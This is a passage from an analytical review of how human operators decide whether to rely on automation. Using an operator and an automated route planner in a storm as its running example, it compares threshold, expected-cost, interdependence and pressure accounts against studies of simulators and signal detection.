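The comparison has to include both the cost of relying and the cost of not relying. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything, so a low miss rate doesn't show that a checker is good unless false alarms are also limited or penalized.

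An operator who receives an alarm can also treat it as evidence to combine with her own observation, instead of choosing between the two. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how an ideal operator would do this. She revises the probability of a real problem according to whether the automation has reported one, then sets how much evidence she requires from her own observation to maximise expected value. After an alarm, she should act on weaker signs than she would after silence. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well an observer can distinguish real problems from harmless variation. In this model, the combined d′ can be at most the square root of the sum of the squares of the operator's and the automation's d′. An operator with a d′ of 1 and automation with a d′ of 2 could together reach about 2.24, which is better than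 either alone.

This is a reason to be careful with the rule in the form pA + c < qM + e. The rule compares only two options, and when the operator has time to look for herself, a third may be better than both. The better she is at the task, the less weight she should give to the automation's report. In the storm, she has eight routes to plan and no time to examine any of them, so the simple comparison is closer to the choice she has.

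### Estimating the risks from observed failures

An operator who does not know p and q might try to learn them from what goes wrong. In 2022 researchers proposed a measure of this kind, which they called relative risk, and tried it on 16 people in a driving simulator. The participants had to stay in lane, keep 5 to 20 metres behind another car and respond to pedestrians. They began with 500 points and lost 2 for drifting out of position, 5 for a wrong or missed button press, 50 for hitting a vehicle and 100 for hitting a pedestrian. They could switch the automation on or off as they drove. At any moment in the drive,

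relative risk = points lost so far with automation on / (points lost so far with automation off + 1)

The added 1 prevents division by zero when a driver has lost no points under manual control. The researchers take a value above 1 to mean that the driver is more likely to lose points with the automation on, and that driving manually is therefore the rational choice.

The measure usefully counts both risks, but the conclusion does not follow, because the formula ignores how much the driver used each mode. Suppose the operator at the ground station gives the planner 900 routes and plans 100 herself, all under high load, and every error loses 100 units. With a 4% error rate, the planner makes 36 errors and loses 3,600 units. With a 10% error rate, she makes 10 errors and loses 1,000. The relative risk is about 3.6, which under this measure means she should stop using the planner. But the planner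 loses an average of 4 units per route, while she loses 10, even before counting her effort.

In the experiment, participants scored higher with the more reliable automation, but after about the first four minutes their relative risk was also higher than with the less reliable automation. The researchers suggest that the best drivers' relative risk rose because they were relying more and more on automation that worked well.

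Relative risk, a term from epidemiology, compares the proportion of people who fall ill in two groups, so it already accounts for the size of each group. Dividing the points lost in each mode by the time spent in that mode would similarly account for differences in time. For the operator's routes, the corrected ratio is 4 to 10, or 0.4.

Even the corrected ratio can mislead. If she gives the planner the easy routes and keeps the difficult ones, its losses will look low partly because of her choices. Rare failures are also easy to miss. A planner that gets 4% of routes wrong has about a 13% chance of producing 50 good ones in a row, after which she might reasonably think it close to perfect. The researchers also concede that their framework can't be used to assess complex risks such as the loss of a human life. An operator can't wait for fatal accidents in each mode before deciding which is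 safer.

### Whether operators know the numbers or use them

The obvious objection to the expected-cost view is that hardly anyone decides this way. An operator in a storm does not know that the planner errs 4% of the time, has never assigned a cost to losing an aircraft, and does not multiply the error rate by that cost.

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that trust is a structure of beliefs and goals, including beliefs about the other party's mind, rather than a bare quantity. These beliefs produce a degree of trust and an estimate of risk, but the decision to rely also depends on a personal threshold for accepting risk. A simple expected-cost calculation leaves out this threshold, since it treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as being as bad as a certain loss of 100. Giving large losses extra weight can fix this, but someone has to decide how much weight to add.

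One version of this comparison does not require arithmetic. In decision field theory, a psychological theory of how preferences form during deliberation, a person's attention moves between possible events. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes how Busemeyer and Townsend's version of the theory applies to automation. The two uncertain events are a fault in the automation and a fault that compromises manual control. To value each option, the model multiplies how good or bad the result would be under each event by the attention the person is giving to that event, then adds the two products. At each step, the person's preference is a fraction of the previous preference plus the current difference in value between the two options. A later model by Gao and Lee defines the preference as trust minus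 self-confidence.

Because the weights represent attention, they need not match the true probabilities. An operator who has just heard about a crash caused by a planner may think of little else and choose to work by hand, even though the error rate is still 4%. This makes the theory more believable as psychology but less useful as a guide to what she should do. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues see it as an advantage that risk enters through the values of the outcomes. Several other models they review omit risk.

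The best reply to the objection is that the comparison is a standard for judging decisions, regardless of how the operator made them. Sheridan and Parasuraman offer theirs as a tool for people who design and evaluate systems, who can often collect error rates that an operator never sees. Research on automated aids already uses similar standards. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* compares teams of people and aids with models that range from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient in combining the two sources of information. Its comparison is meant to support cost-benefit analyses of aids that people are prone to disuse.

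*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, shows why it is useful to compare people's performance with the best performance possible with the same aid. Participants detected signals with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. They did better with either of the two more reliable aids than with the 60% one, but they came closest to the best possible performance with the 60% aid. The thesis explains that the best way to use a very poor aid is to ignore it, so people who neglect its advice lose little. Performance alone would have shown the improvement with better aids, but not how much of their value people failed to use.

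The operator also doesn't need to know the exact probabilities, only whether the planner's error rate is above or below the break-even rate. Under high load with equal losses, the break-even rate is 11%, so a rough belief that the planner gets "a few in a hundred" wrong is enough. The comparison is harder when the two rates are close, but a wrong choice then tends to matter less. If each planner error causes a loss of 300, for example, the break-even rate is 3.7% and the true rate is 4%. Telling these apart with any confidence would take more than 10,000 routes, but the wrong choice adds an average loss of only 1 unit per route.

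This reassurance does not apply to estimates of the losses. If a planner error costs 3,000 but everyone believes it costs 300, relying on the planner under high load has an expected cost of 120 per route, compared with 11 for planning by hand. Estimates of loss are poorest for rare disasters, and ordinary experience with the planner will not correct them.

The rule can at least separate the reasons for a bad decision when it is used as a standard. Suppose an operator plans by hand in the storm, when an error by either her or the planner costs 100. If she believes the planner gets 15% of routes wrong, her choice is sensible, because she expects relying on it to cost 15, compared with 11 for planning by hand. Showing her the planner's record should then change her mind. If she knows the figure is 4% and still refuses, better information about the planner will not help. She may overrate her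 own planning, or count a loss that the designers left out, such as being blamed for an error she did not make.

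## Interdependence as the source of the need to trust

On the expected-cost view, the operator's need for the planner equals the cost of doing without it. The interdependence view attributes that cost to how the work is divided, meaning who can do which part and who has to wait for whom.

### Required and opportunistic dependencies

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a method for designing machines that work jointly with people, distinguishes two kinds of dependency. A dependency is required, or hard, when one party lacks the capacity to do the work without the other, and opportunistic, or soft, when that party could do it alone but would do better with help. The planner cannot determine which missions matter, so it has a hard dependency on the operator for priorities. The operator can compare a route with the weather radar herself, but a warning from the planner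 would save her time, so she has a soft dependency on the planner for warnings.

A worker who has only a soft dependency on automation can turn down its help and lose a little time or accuracy. If the dependency is hard, turning down the help means leaving the work undone, so the need to trust is much stronger. A soft dependency can become hard during a shift, because capacity includes having enough time. Suppose the worker takes five minutes to plan a route by hand. On a quiet morning, an automated route planner is a convenience. If a storm leaves her ten minutes to plan eight routes, she can plan only two by hand and has a hard dependency on the planner for the other six.

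Verhagen and colleagues, in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, use a stricter test, in which interdependence is required only when neither party can do something competently alone but the two could do it together. Rerouting the whole fleet passes this test, because the planner cannot set the priorities and the operator cannot do the calculations in time. Drawing one route does not, because either of them could do it alone.

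### Reward, alternatives and preference

Johnson and Bradshaw (2021), in *The Role of Interdependence in Trust*, extend Mayer and colleagues' model, in which a person relies on another party when trust exceeds perceived risk. In their version, the decision also depends on the reward, the activity, the available alternatives and the person's preference.

Reward is now separate from perceived risk instead of being one of its stakes, so the operator can think the planner is as dangerous as before and still rely on it because more aircraft will get home. The activity matters because she may need the planner for one part of the job but not for another, such as deciding which mission goes first.

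Someone can come to depend on a system she does not fully trust because she lacks good alternatives. On a quiet day, the operator could plan by hand, ask a colleague or keep the aircraft on the ground. In the storm, the aircraft are already flying, the colleague has gone home and there is no time to plan eight routes by hand. The planner has not improved, but her other options have become worse or impossible. The extended model therefore covers cooperation without trust, which Mayer and colleagues set aside.

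Preference accounts for differences in choice that the model's other factors do not explain. One operator enjoys planning routes and another finds it tedious, so they may choose differently even with the same trust, risk and alternatives. Including preference is realistic, but it makes the model harder to test. A researcher who infers an operator's preference from her choice can explain any choice, so he would have to ask about her preference beforehand. Like Lee and See's account, the model does not weight its factors, so it cannot predict what she will do when reward and risk both rise.

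### Relying on the planner for part of the job

The planner and the operator could share the work in the storm instead of one of them doing everything. *Coactive Design* includes a procedure called interdependence analysis for finding such arrangements. The designer lists the parts of a job, rates how well each party could do each part alone, and then asks how the other party could help, either because its help is essential or because it would make the work faster or more reliable. The simplified analysis of the storm below adds two columns, for risk and need.

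| Part of the job | Planner | Operator | Arrangement | Risk of relying | Need to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the missions | Cannot do it | Can do it alone | She ranks them and gives the planner the order | None | None |
| Drawing eight routes in ten minutes | Can do it, with some errors | Can draw two | Partial delegation: she draws the two most dangerous | Lower, because the planner no longer handles the worst cases | Lower, but still there for six routes |
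| Checking routes against the weather | Can do it from an hour-old forecast | Can do it from live radar, if she has time | Monitoring: she checks routes before releasing them | Lower, because she catches some errors | Higher, because checking takes time she could spend planning |
| Keeping the aircraft apart | Can do it alone | Cannot follow all 28 pairs | Backup: a second program can make aircraft circle at separate heights | Lower, because a failure does less damage | Lower for the planner, but she now depends on the backup |

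Monitoring makes the planner both safer to use and harder to do without. A single score for trust or risk would not show both effects. The arrangements also use the same ten minutes, so if she spends them drawing two routes, she has no time left to check the other six.

An invented example shows how partial delegation can reduce expected loss. Suppose an error causes a loss of 1,000 units on each of two aircraft carrying blood and 100 on each of the other six. The planner gets 4% of routes wrong, so giving it all eight has an expected loss of 104. If the operator draws the two dangerous routes herself, with a 2% error rate and effort equivalent to a loss of 1 unit per route, the total falls to 66. Her error rate would be 10% if she had many aircraft to manage, so she outperforms the planner on the dangerous routes only because she relies on it for the routine ones.

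The planner's design partly determines whether she can divide the job like this. Johnson and colleagues argue that in joint work each party must be able to see what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do next and influence it. If a planner sends out eight finished routes at once and the operator can't hold any back, she has to use all of them or none, even if she would prefer to rely on it for only six.

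### How much trust a situation requires

Detweiler and Broekens (2009), in *Trust in Online Technology*, ask what makes a situation require trust in the first place. They name four elements. The person has a goal that depends on someone else's actions, feels unable to control those actions, is uncertain whether the other party is able to perform them, and is uncertain whether the other party is benevolent, meaning willing to perform them. Perceived risk is a consequence of these elements, so it is not on the list itself. They combine the elements in a formula for the amount of trust needed:

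T = G(1 − C)((1 − A) + (1 − B)) − P

G is the importance of the goal, C is perceived control, A is perceived ability, B is perceived benevolence, and P is the person's general propensity to trust. The formula for technology omits benevolence because a machine has no intentions, which leaves G(1 − C)(1 − A) − P.

T is the trust a person must have before she can depend on the other party, which is different from the external pressure to rely. If G is 1 and the operator puts the planner's ability at 0.6, the trust required, before subtracting her propensity, is 0.1 when she has time to intervene and her control is 0.75. It rises to 0.3 when the storm cuts her control to 0.25. Detweiler and Broekens write that she cannot depend on the planner unless she has as much trust as the situation requires. Their formula therefore makes the planner harder to rely on when she most needs it, because it has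 no term for her alternatives.

The omission also causes a problem when the operator is certain that the planner is useless. A is then 0, and the formula gives its highest requirement. Detweiler and Broekens contradict this result in their text, where they say that certainty that the other party is incapable removes the need for trust, because the person will find someone else or change the goal. Their reasoning assumes that someone else is available.

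The researchers tested the model with a website that posed as a new investment product, with a software agent that would invest the user's money. Participants chose an amount for it to invest. Some saw a graph of past performance attributed to a verified source, while others saw one attributed to the software itself, which should have left them less certain of its ability. Some could undo their decision before committing to it and others could not, which should have changed their sense of control and made four groups in total. About 80 people visited the first page and 26 finished the questionnaire.

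Neither change had a significant effect on anything Detweiler and Broekens measured. The amounts invested also did not differ significantly between the two groups of six people that differed only in the source of the graph. More than half the participants spent less than a minute on the main page, so many of them may not have noticed the differences. Across all 26 people, trust correlated positively with perceived ability (0.61) and negatively with perceived risk (−0.68). Perceived ability and perceived risk were negatively correlated (−0.42).

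Although they read the correlations as support for the model, the support is weak. The formula concerns how much trust people needed, but the questionnaire measured how much they had. None of the three correlations involves the importance of the goal or the sense of control, the parts of the model that come from the structure of the task. People who think software is capable generally also trust it and think it safe, so almost any theory of trust would predict the same pattern.

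### Need as a structure of payoffs

Razin and Feigh account for alternatives, which the formula leaves out. They use interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Thibaut and Kelley developed in the 1950s to describe how much each party in a relationship controls what happens to the other. In Razin and Feigh's example, a driver can rely on an autonomous car or drive it by hand, and the payoffs include feelings such as regret.

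| | The car would work | The car would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Driver relies on it | 50 | −100 |
| Driver takes over | −50 (an accident, and regret) | 30 (satisfaction) |

Three quantities describe her position. Reflexive control is the average difference her own choice makes. Relying on the car averages −25 and driving by hand averages −10, so her reflexive control is −15, which slightly favors driving by hand. Fate control is the average difference the car makes by working or failing, which is 35. Bilateral control is what she gains on average by matching her choice to the car's performance, relying on it when it works and driving by hand when it fails. This is by far the largest of the three, at 115.

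She should rely on the car if she thinks the probability that it will work is greater than

1/2 − reflexive control / (2 × bilateral control)

This comes to about 57%. If she is exhausted and both outcomes of driving by hand are worse by 40, reflexive control rises to 25, the other two quantities stay the same, and the required probability falls to 39%. Razin and Feigh note that this is mathematically the same as what some game theorists call "neediness". Need therefore lowers the trust a person requires before she will rely, as it does on the expected-cost view.

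They also adapt a trust index that the psychologist John Gottman developed for intimate relationships. The index equals 1/2 + reflexive control / (2 × fate control). They call trust freely given when the index is between 0.5 and 1, and forced or coerced when it is between 0 and 0.5. The rested driver scores 0.29 and the exhausted one 0.86, so by these labels she trusts more freely once her alternative has got worse, which is an odd use of "freely".

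If driving by hand gets worse by 60, the index passes 1, which Razin and Feigh describe as coerced over-trust. But they also hold that a trust interaction does not exist above 1, because trusting someone means risking more than you would by refusing. The driver's worst outcome is now −110 by hand and −100 if she lets the car drive, so she does not risk more by relying on it. Similarly, if an operator's aircraft will certainly be lost without new routes, using the planner cannot make her outcome worse, so calling her reliance trust adds little.

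Razin and Feigh tested the approach on data from a game theory competition in which 116 students had played 240 games for money. They kept the 106 games that met their conditions for a trust game. The index and how much the other player stood to gain by cooperating were the best predictors of whether people trusted. These predicted the choices better than rational self-interest or fairness rules did.

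A second experiment used written scenarios, such as following a robot out of a burning building or letting a stranger watch one's luggage. Sixty people each made decisions in eight scenarios, half with machines and half with people, and each scenario came with a payoff table. The gain from coordination came first in the resulting decision tree, followed by the other party's own incentive and then the index. Those three alone classified 70% of the choices correctly. More complex models fitted the data better but were noticeably worse at prediction. Most participants said they had concentrated on the table more than the story, and nobody was short of time. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to payoffs they are given, whereas the operator in the storm has to work out the payoffs herself.

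### Depending on something that does not depend on you

One fair objection is that interdependence is mutual, while dependence on a machine is not. The planner needs the operator's priorities to produce useful routes, but it loses nothing if an aircraft crashes. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), a dialogue between social science and robotics, goes further and argues that trust is by definition a reciprocal commitment, so roboticists who speak of trust in a robot are using an impoverished notion. The roboticists it quotes reply that one party can trust another without being trusted in return.

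That reply shows that the operator still needs to trust the planner, since this need requires only that her results depend on it. Reciprocity matters more for whether her reliance is safe. A human colleague who knows that eight aircraft depend on him may take extra care, or say that he is not up to the task, so her dependence on him sometimes also gives her a reason to trust him. Her dependence on the planner gives her no such reason, because it will calculate the same routes however much she needs them.

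Razin and Feigh deal with the missing stake by treating the machine's payoffs as those of its owners or manufacturer, who lose sales when it fails. This is reasonable over years, since a manufacturer with a reputation to protect will probably build a better planner, but it doesn't help the operator during the storm. This substitution also weakens one of their results. Their models worked about equally well for human and machine partners, but participants saw the machine's payoffs in the same kind of table as a person's, so the experiment gave the machine a stake that real automation lacks.

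*Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (2021) argues that trust between people and robots may not be one-way, because people may trust a robot more if it expresses trust in them. If so, this is a reason for caution, since a route planner that expressed confidence in its operator might gain her trust without producing better routes.

*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) provides the best evidence on the difference between human and machine partners. Its pasteurisation experiments linked trust more closely to delegation when people knew their partner was a machine. In the second experiment, the researchers also asked operators how trustworthy they thought a human partner would find them. Operators who expected to seem untrustworthy delegated more when they believed their partner was a person, but this expectation made no difference when the partner was a machine.

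The same controller ran the pump in both cases, so the work made the operators equally dependent on it. Yet their decisions differed according to what they believed they were depending on, so the structure of the work cannot fully explain those decisions. For automation, though, the result is mildly encouraging for the interdependence view. An operator who delegates to a machine does not have to wonder what it thinks of her, so an account based on the structure of the work misses one fewer social consideration.

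## Reliance that comes from pressure and not from trust

The operator's opinion of the planner plays some part in her decision on the threshold, expected-cost and interdependence views, but it may play none on the pressure view. In that case, she uses the planner because she is tired, because it has already displayed a route or because her unit ordered her to, and she would have done the same even if she had thought worse of it.

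*A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. He may still base a sentence on its output because he has no alternative or wants to pass on some of the responsibility. *Trust in Management Information Systems (MIS)* presents a theoretical model of how staff use software that analyses an organisation's data. In this model, instructions and work routines can also affect use without first changing anyone's trust.

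People who build AI systems for decision-making disagree about whether use of a system shows that people trust it. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven such people and seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions. The head of a small company whose software evaluates law cases said that users may follow its recommendations because they "have no other solutions". A researcher at another company thought that if people use the system and few complain, "we can consider that trust is not broken". Both were giving opinions rather than reporting observations of users.

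The case for attributing reliance to pressure rather than trust is strongest when almost nobody can refuse. In an invented example, half the operators at a station trust the automated planner. On calm days, 80% of the operators who trust it use it, compared with 20% of the others, so seeing an operator use it raises the probability that she trusts it from 50% to 80%. In a storm, those shares rise to 95% and 90%, and seeing her use it raises the probability only to about 51%. Refusal in the storm is more informative, because an operator who refuses is twice as likely to distrust the planner as to trust it. Use would provide no evidence about trust only if both groups were equally likely to use the planner.

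### Shortcuts, relative trust and effort

*A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), describes several causes of reliance besides trust. It starts from research on why groups often achieve less than their members could, and treats an operator and her automated aid as a group of two. In this framework, cognitive, social and motivational processes together determine whether she uses the aid.

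The cognitive process is automation bias, Mosier and Skitka's term for using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information. In the extreme case, the operator adopts the aid's answer at once, while in milder cases she considers other information but gives the aid's answer too much weight. Layton, Smith and McCoy found that many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored other plans less than pilots who received no plan.

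Trust in the social process is relative, because the operator compares how reliable she thinks the aid is with how reliable she thinks she is. Both estimates can be wrong. People tend to overrate their own performance, and many also expect too much of machines. Before one experiment, students predicted that an automated aid would make about 14 errors in 200 trials and a human helper about 46. Dzindolet and colleagues call this expectation about machines a "bias toward automation". It differs from automation bias, a shortcut that people might equally take with human advice. The social process also includes two motives for self-reliance, the wish to feel in control and a sense of moral obligation to do one's own work.

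In the motivational process, the less effort the operator puts into a task, the more of it she leaves to the aid. Her effort depends on whether she thinks it is needed, whether success would lead to a good outcome, and whether that outcome is worth the work. The work is harder for her when she is tired, bored or busy with other tasks. At the end of a night shift, she may accept the planner's route because she is tired, whatever she thinks of the planner.

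The motivational process still depends partly on trust, because an operator who thinks the planner is better than she is may feel dispensable and stop trying. Fatigue and boredom are better evidence that reliance can come from pressure, since they can increase it without changing her opinion of the planner. The effort of switching between manual and automatic control can raise or lower reliance, because it tends to keep her in whichever mode she started with.

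The framework is less definite about what happens when more depends on the result. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that high rewards and penalties will make people work harder and rely less on automation, sometimes to the point of disuse. But they also predict that higher rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in their own experiments. Both could be true if people sometimes put the extra effort into the task and sometimes into deciding whether to rely on themselves or the aid, but the framework does not specify when each would happen.

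### The soldier-detection experiments

In these experiments, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. About half contained a soldier, and each photograph was shown for three-quarters of a second. The aid, a "contrast detector", reported whether a soldier was probably present.

In one experiment, students saw the detector's answer before making their decision. They knew that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group, and they could take as long as they liked to answer. They erred 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that the students were more prone to misuse than to disuse, and take this as indirect evidence of automation bias.

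This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Anyone who gives some weight to a detector that is usually right will tend to make more errors when it is wrong, even if she weighs its answers perfectly. The detector is also wrong less often than it is right. If the two figures were ordinary error rates and held for the 90% detector, a student would make about 5 errors on the 20 photographs it got wrong and about 23 on the 180 it got right. Stronger evidence of bias is that students did not rely more on the more reliable detectors, as they should have if they were weighing the advice by its quality. However, they learned the detector's reliability only at the start, and Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that continual feedback might have changed the result.

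In a second set of experiments, students gave their own answer and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's answer. After all the photographs, some learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then chose whether to be rewarded for her own answers or the detector's in ten randomly chosen trials, earning a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer. Among students who learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that made half as many errors as they did.

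The students also explained their choices in writing. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the detector less than themselves. Some felt they ought to earn the coupons by their own work; 24 students gave this reason when the aid was another person, but only 9 when it was a machine. Among students who had learned that the aid was about as accurate as they were, 71% said they would earn no more by relying on it. That would explain having no preference, but these students preferred to use their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on themselves gave the students an illusion of control.

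A student who believes that the detector is better may still bet on herself. *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task* (Beck, McKinney and colleagues, 2009) calls it an intent error when a person knows which option is better and disregards it, and an appraisal error when she cannot tell which is better. The experiment told operators how many errors they and an automated device had made. Some then chose between the device and their own performance, while others chose between the device and another person. Disuse was more common, and misuse less common, among operators who could choose their own performance. The researchers call this a John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill.

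These results show that people's reliance on a machine doesn't always match their opinion of it, but mostly because pride and a sense of fairness kept them from using a machine they had reason to trust. Supporting the pressure view also requires evidence of the opposite, that people use machines they distrust. The students who followed the detector's wrong answers are poor evidence of this, because people who expect a machine to be right 93% of the time may well follow it out of trust.

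Besides the order of the answers, the two sets of experiments differed in what they measured. The first measured how much the detector influenced people's judgment of each photograph, while the second measured a single choice about payment after the work was over. By then, choosing the detector saved no effort, so the second set lacked one of the framework's main reasons for relying on automation. A better test would keep the task and the measure the same and vary only the timing of the detector's answer. To test the pressure view itself, it would also have to put people under pressure, which neither set did.

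### What behaviour reveals about trust

Operators who distrust a system may still rely on it because they are overloaded or poorly trained. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats this as an example of the inverse problem, which is what psychologists call the difficulty of inferring the causes of behaviour from the behaviour itself.

Some behaviours are better evidence of trust than others. Reliance is often passive, so an operator who leaves the planner running may simply not be paying attention. According to the guide, delegation is a stronger signal because she has to hand over a task she could have done herself. Taking control back is a sign of distrust, especially as operators are reluctant to switch. But these differences matter less when the operator is following orders. If her unit requires her to delegate, delegating shows obedience as much as trust.

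Timing is also hard to interpret. Researchers take quick acceptance of a recommendation as a sign of trust, assuming the operator saw no need to think it over. They also take a slow reaction to an alarm as a sign of trust, assuming she was relying on the automation to do the monitoring. But an overloaded operator who doesn't trust the automation might accept advice quickly to save time and react late to alarms because she is busy with other tasks.

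Researchers can measure the influence of advice more precisely by recording the operator's own estimate first. Eckhardt and colleagues describe the "weight of advice", which for numerical estimates is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the operator first estimates that a flight will take 40 minutes, the planner estimates 60 and she settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. The weight measures how far she moved towards the planner's estimate, but not why. She might have trusted the planner, or she might have had no time to work out why the two estimates differed.

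*Measurement of Trust in Automation* recommends pairing behavioural measures with questionnaires for this reason. However, questionnaires usually interrupt the task, and their results do not match behaviour closely. An operator under orders may also hesitate to tell her employer that she distrusts the planner. Even so, a low trust score from someone who keeps using the planner is evidence of pressure, which her behaviour alone would not reveal.

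### Signs of pressured reliance

An observer can also look at whether an operator who relies on a system uses workarounds. *Trust in Management Information Systems (MIS)* defines trustful use as deliberate use without a felt need for workarounds, so a person can use a system regularly without using it trustfully. It cites a study by Thielsch and colleagues in which trustful use was associated with greater well-being, better performance and more satisfaction than distrustful use.

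| What the operator does | Why it suggests pressure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps checking the planner's routes | She doubts that they are sound | She will have to answer for any error, or she has little else to do |
| Prepares a fallback, such as a route drawn by hand | She expects the planner to fail | A failure is unlikely but would be disastrous |
| Works around the planner, for example by entering false weather limits to get the route she wants | She is meeting a requirement without accepting the planner's judgement | The planner is generally good but unsuited to this job |
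| Stops using the planner when the pressure lifts | The pressure was keeping her there | Planning by hand has become easier |

Checking can mislead as a sign of distrust, even though it is one of the main ones. According to the management-systems model, staff who are accountable for a decision may check it extensively against the source data even if they trust the system. The absence of checking can mislead too. In the storm, the pressure that makes the operator rely on the planner also leaves her no time to check eight routes, so she looks as if she trusts it completely even though she distrusts it.

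Quitting the planner after a pressure lifts is better evidence, but its value depends on the pressure. The end of a storm also makes planning by hand easier, so she may go back to it without trusting the planner any less. Withdrawing an order is a clearer test because it changes neither the planner nor the work. If she stops using the planner the next day, she was probably using it because of the order.

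If she carries on, the result is less clear, because she might still be using the planner out of habit. In Lee and Moray's experiment, people running a simulated juice pasteurisation plant rarely changed which parts they controlled by hand during a session, even after a failure. Researchers could reduce this problem by having operators choose a mode at the start of each shift, with neither already on.

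### Whether accepting vulnerability is already trust

A defender of the threshold view can reply that pressured reliance is a kind of trust. The operator uses the planner knowing that it may fail, so she is willing to be vulnerable, whether she uses it because it has a good record or because she was ordered to.

For Mayer and colleagues, trust also requires the operator to expect that the other party will do something that matters to her. An operator who is willing to rely on the planner only because she fears a reprimand does not meet this condition. An operator who thinks eight mediocre routes are better than eight late ones partly meets it, because she expects the planner to do something useful.

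Mayer and colleagues describe cases of cooperation without trust that also differ from the operator's. In one, an employee cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him, which removes most of the employee's risk. The operator, ordered to use the planner, is under threat herself and remains fully exposed to the planner's mistakes. Mayer and colleagues' explanation of cooperation without trust does not cover someone who is highly vulnerable and expects little of the planner.

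They also quote the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom trust involves choosing one action over others despite the possibility of disappointment. By this test, an operator with no alternative does not trust the planner, but one who could refuse and accept a reprimand has made a choice, so her reliance could count as trust.

Some of this dispute is only about words. Suppose two researchers agree that the operator expects the planner to get 15% of routes wrong, uses it because she was ordered to, and would stop if the order lapsed. If one calls this trust and the other doesn't, no experiment can settle their disagreement, because they both predict the same behavior.

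If one of them thinks that pressure has changed what she expects of the planner, they disagree about facts and not only about wording. She should then estimate a lower error rate even though the planner's record is the same, check less even when she has time, and be more inclined to keep relying on it after the order lapses. If pressure affects only her behaviour, her estimate should stay the same and she should start checking again as soon as she has time. One of the developers whom Vereschak and colleagues interviewed described something similar to the first case, saying that when people cannot evaluate everything, they fall back on "I just trust you to do the right thing".

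The two views also disagree about whether the operator is still comparing her options. Both allow her to rely on a planner she thinks is poor, so researchers cannot tell them apart by observing reliance without much trust, but they might by making the planner worse. In the earlier example, where every error cost 100 units, a busy operator could accept a planner error rate of up to 11%. If researchers raised the rate from 4% to 9% and told her, she should keep using the planner on either view. If they raised it to 20%, an operator who was comparing costs should go back to planning by hand, while one relying out of habit or automation bias might keep using the planner.

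An order complicates this test because the penalty for disobeying it is one of the costs she would compare. If she minds a reprimand as much as losing 2 units per route, the acceptable error rate rises only to 13%, so she should still quit at 20%. If she minds it as much as losing 10 units per route, the acceptable rate rises to 21%, and both views predict that she will stay.

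## Does higher risk make operators rely less?

The threshold view predicts that an operator will rely on the planner less when her aircraft carry blood instead of cameras, provided her trust stays the same. On the expected-cost view, her choice depends on whether the extra loss comes from the planner's errors, her own errors, or delay.

The other two views are less definite. On the interdependence view, higher stakes matter most when they take away an alternative, such as waiting until she has time to draw the routes. They might also lead her to divide the work differently, for example by checking only the routes of aircraft that carry blood. On the pressure view, she may use the planner whatever is at stake, because she has been ordered to or has no time to do otherwise. Dzindolet and colleagues expected high rewards and penalties to make people work harder and leave less to automation,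 but an operator who is already working as hard as she can cannot do that.

### A simulated motorway in sun and rain

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tested 40 drivers aged 19 to 52 in a simulator. The drivers had little or no experience of automated driving. Their car had conditional driving automation, which steers, controls its speed and monitors the road. Drivers may do something else while it does so, but they must take over when the car signals and notice certain failures on their own. Each drive covered the same 33 km of motorway in about 15 minutes, and drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet.

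In the low-risk drive, the weather was sunny and the automation worked well. In the high-risk drive, heavy rain cut visibility, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told drivers that half their advertised pay depended on how the drive went. Everyone actually received the full amount. The researchers asked drivers eight times during each drive how much they trusted the system at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also counted how often drivers switched the automation off and used eye-tracking glasses to record where drivers looked.

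| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% | 0.72 |

Ebinger and colleagues call all three effects large, though the last is a little under 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect. The takeover figures come from 34 of the drivers and the eye-tracking figures from 33.

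The drivers relied less on the automation in the riskier drive, as the threshold view predicts. Their trust also fell, by almost two points on a seven-point scale, which is harder to reconcile with that view. Mayer and colleagues treat the danger of the situation as separate from trust, so rain should have changed what the drivers did without changing what they thought of the car. The fall suggests that the drivers either took the weather into account when rating their trust or had come to think less of the automation.

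### Danger, or a less capable car

Ebinger and colleagues rightly say that a slight swerve is not critical in itself but is a sign that something worse could happen. But a car that drifts towards the line four times is also worse at staying in its lane, so the drivers had good reason to think less of it. The researchers asked for trust ratings 10 and 90 seconds after each swerve, so the average reflects trust shortly after the driver watched the car drift.

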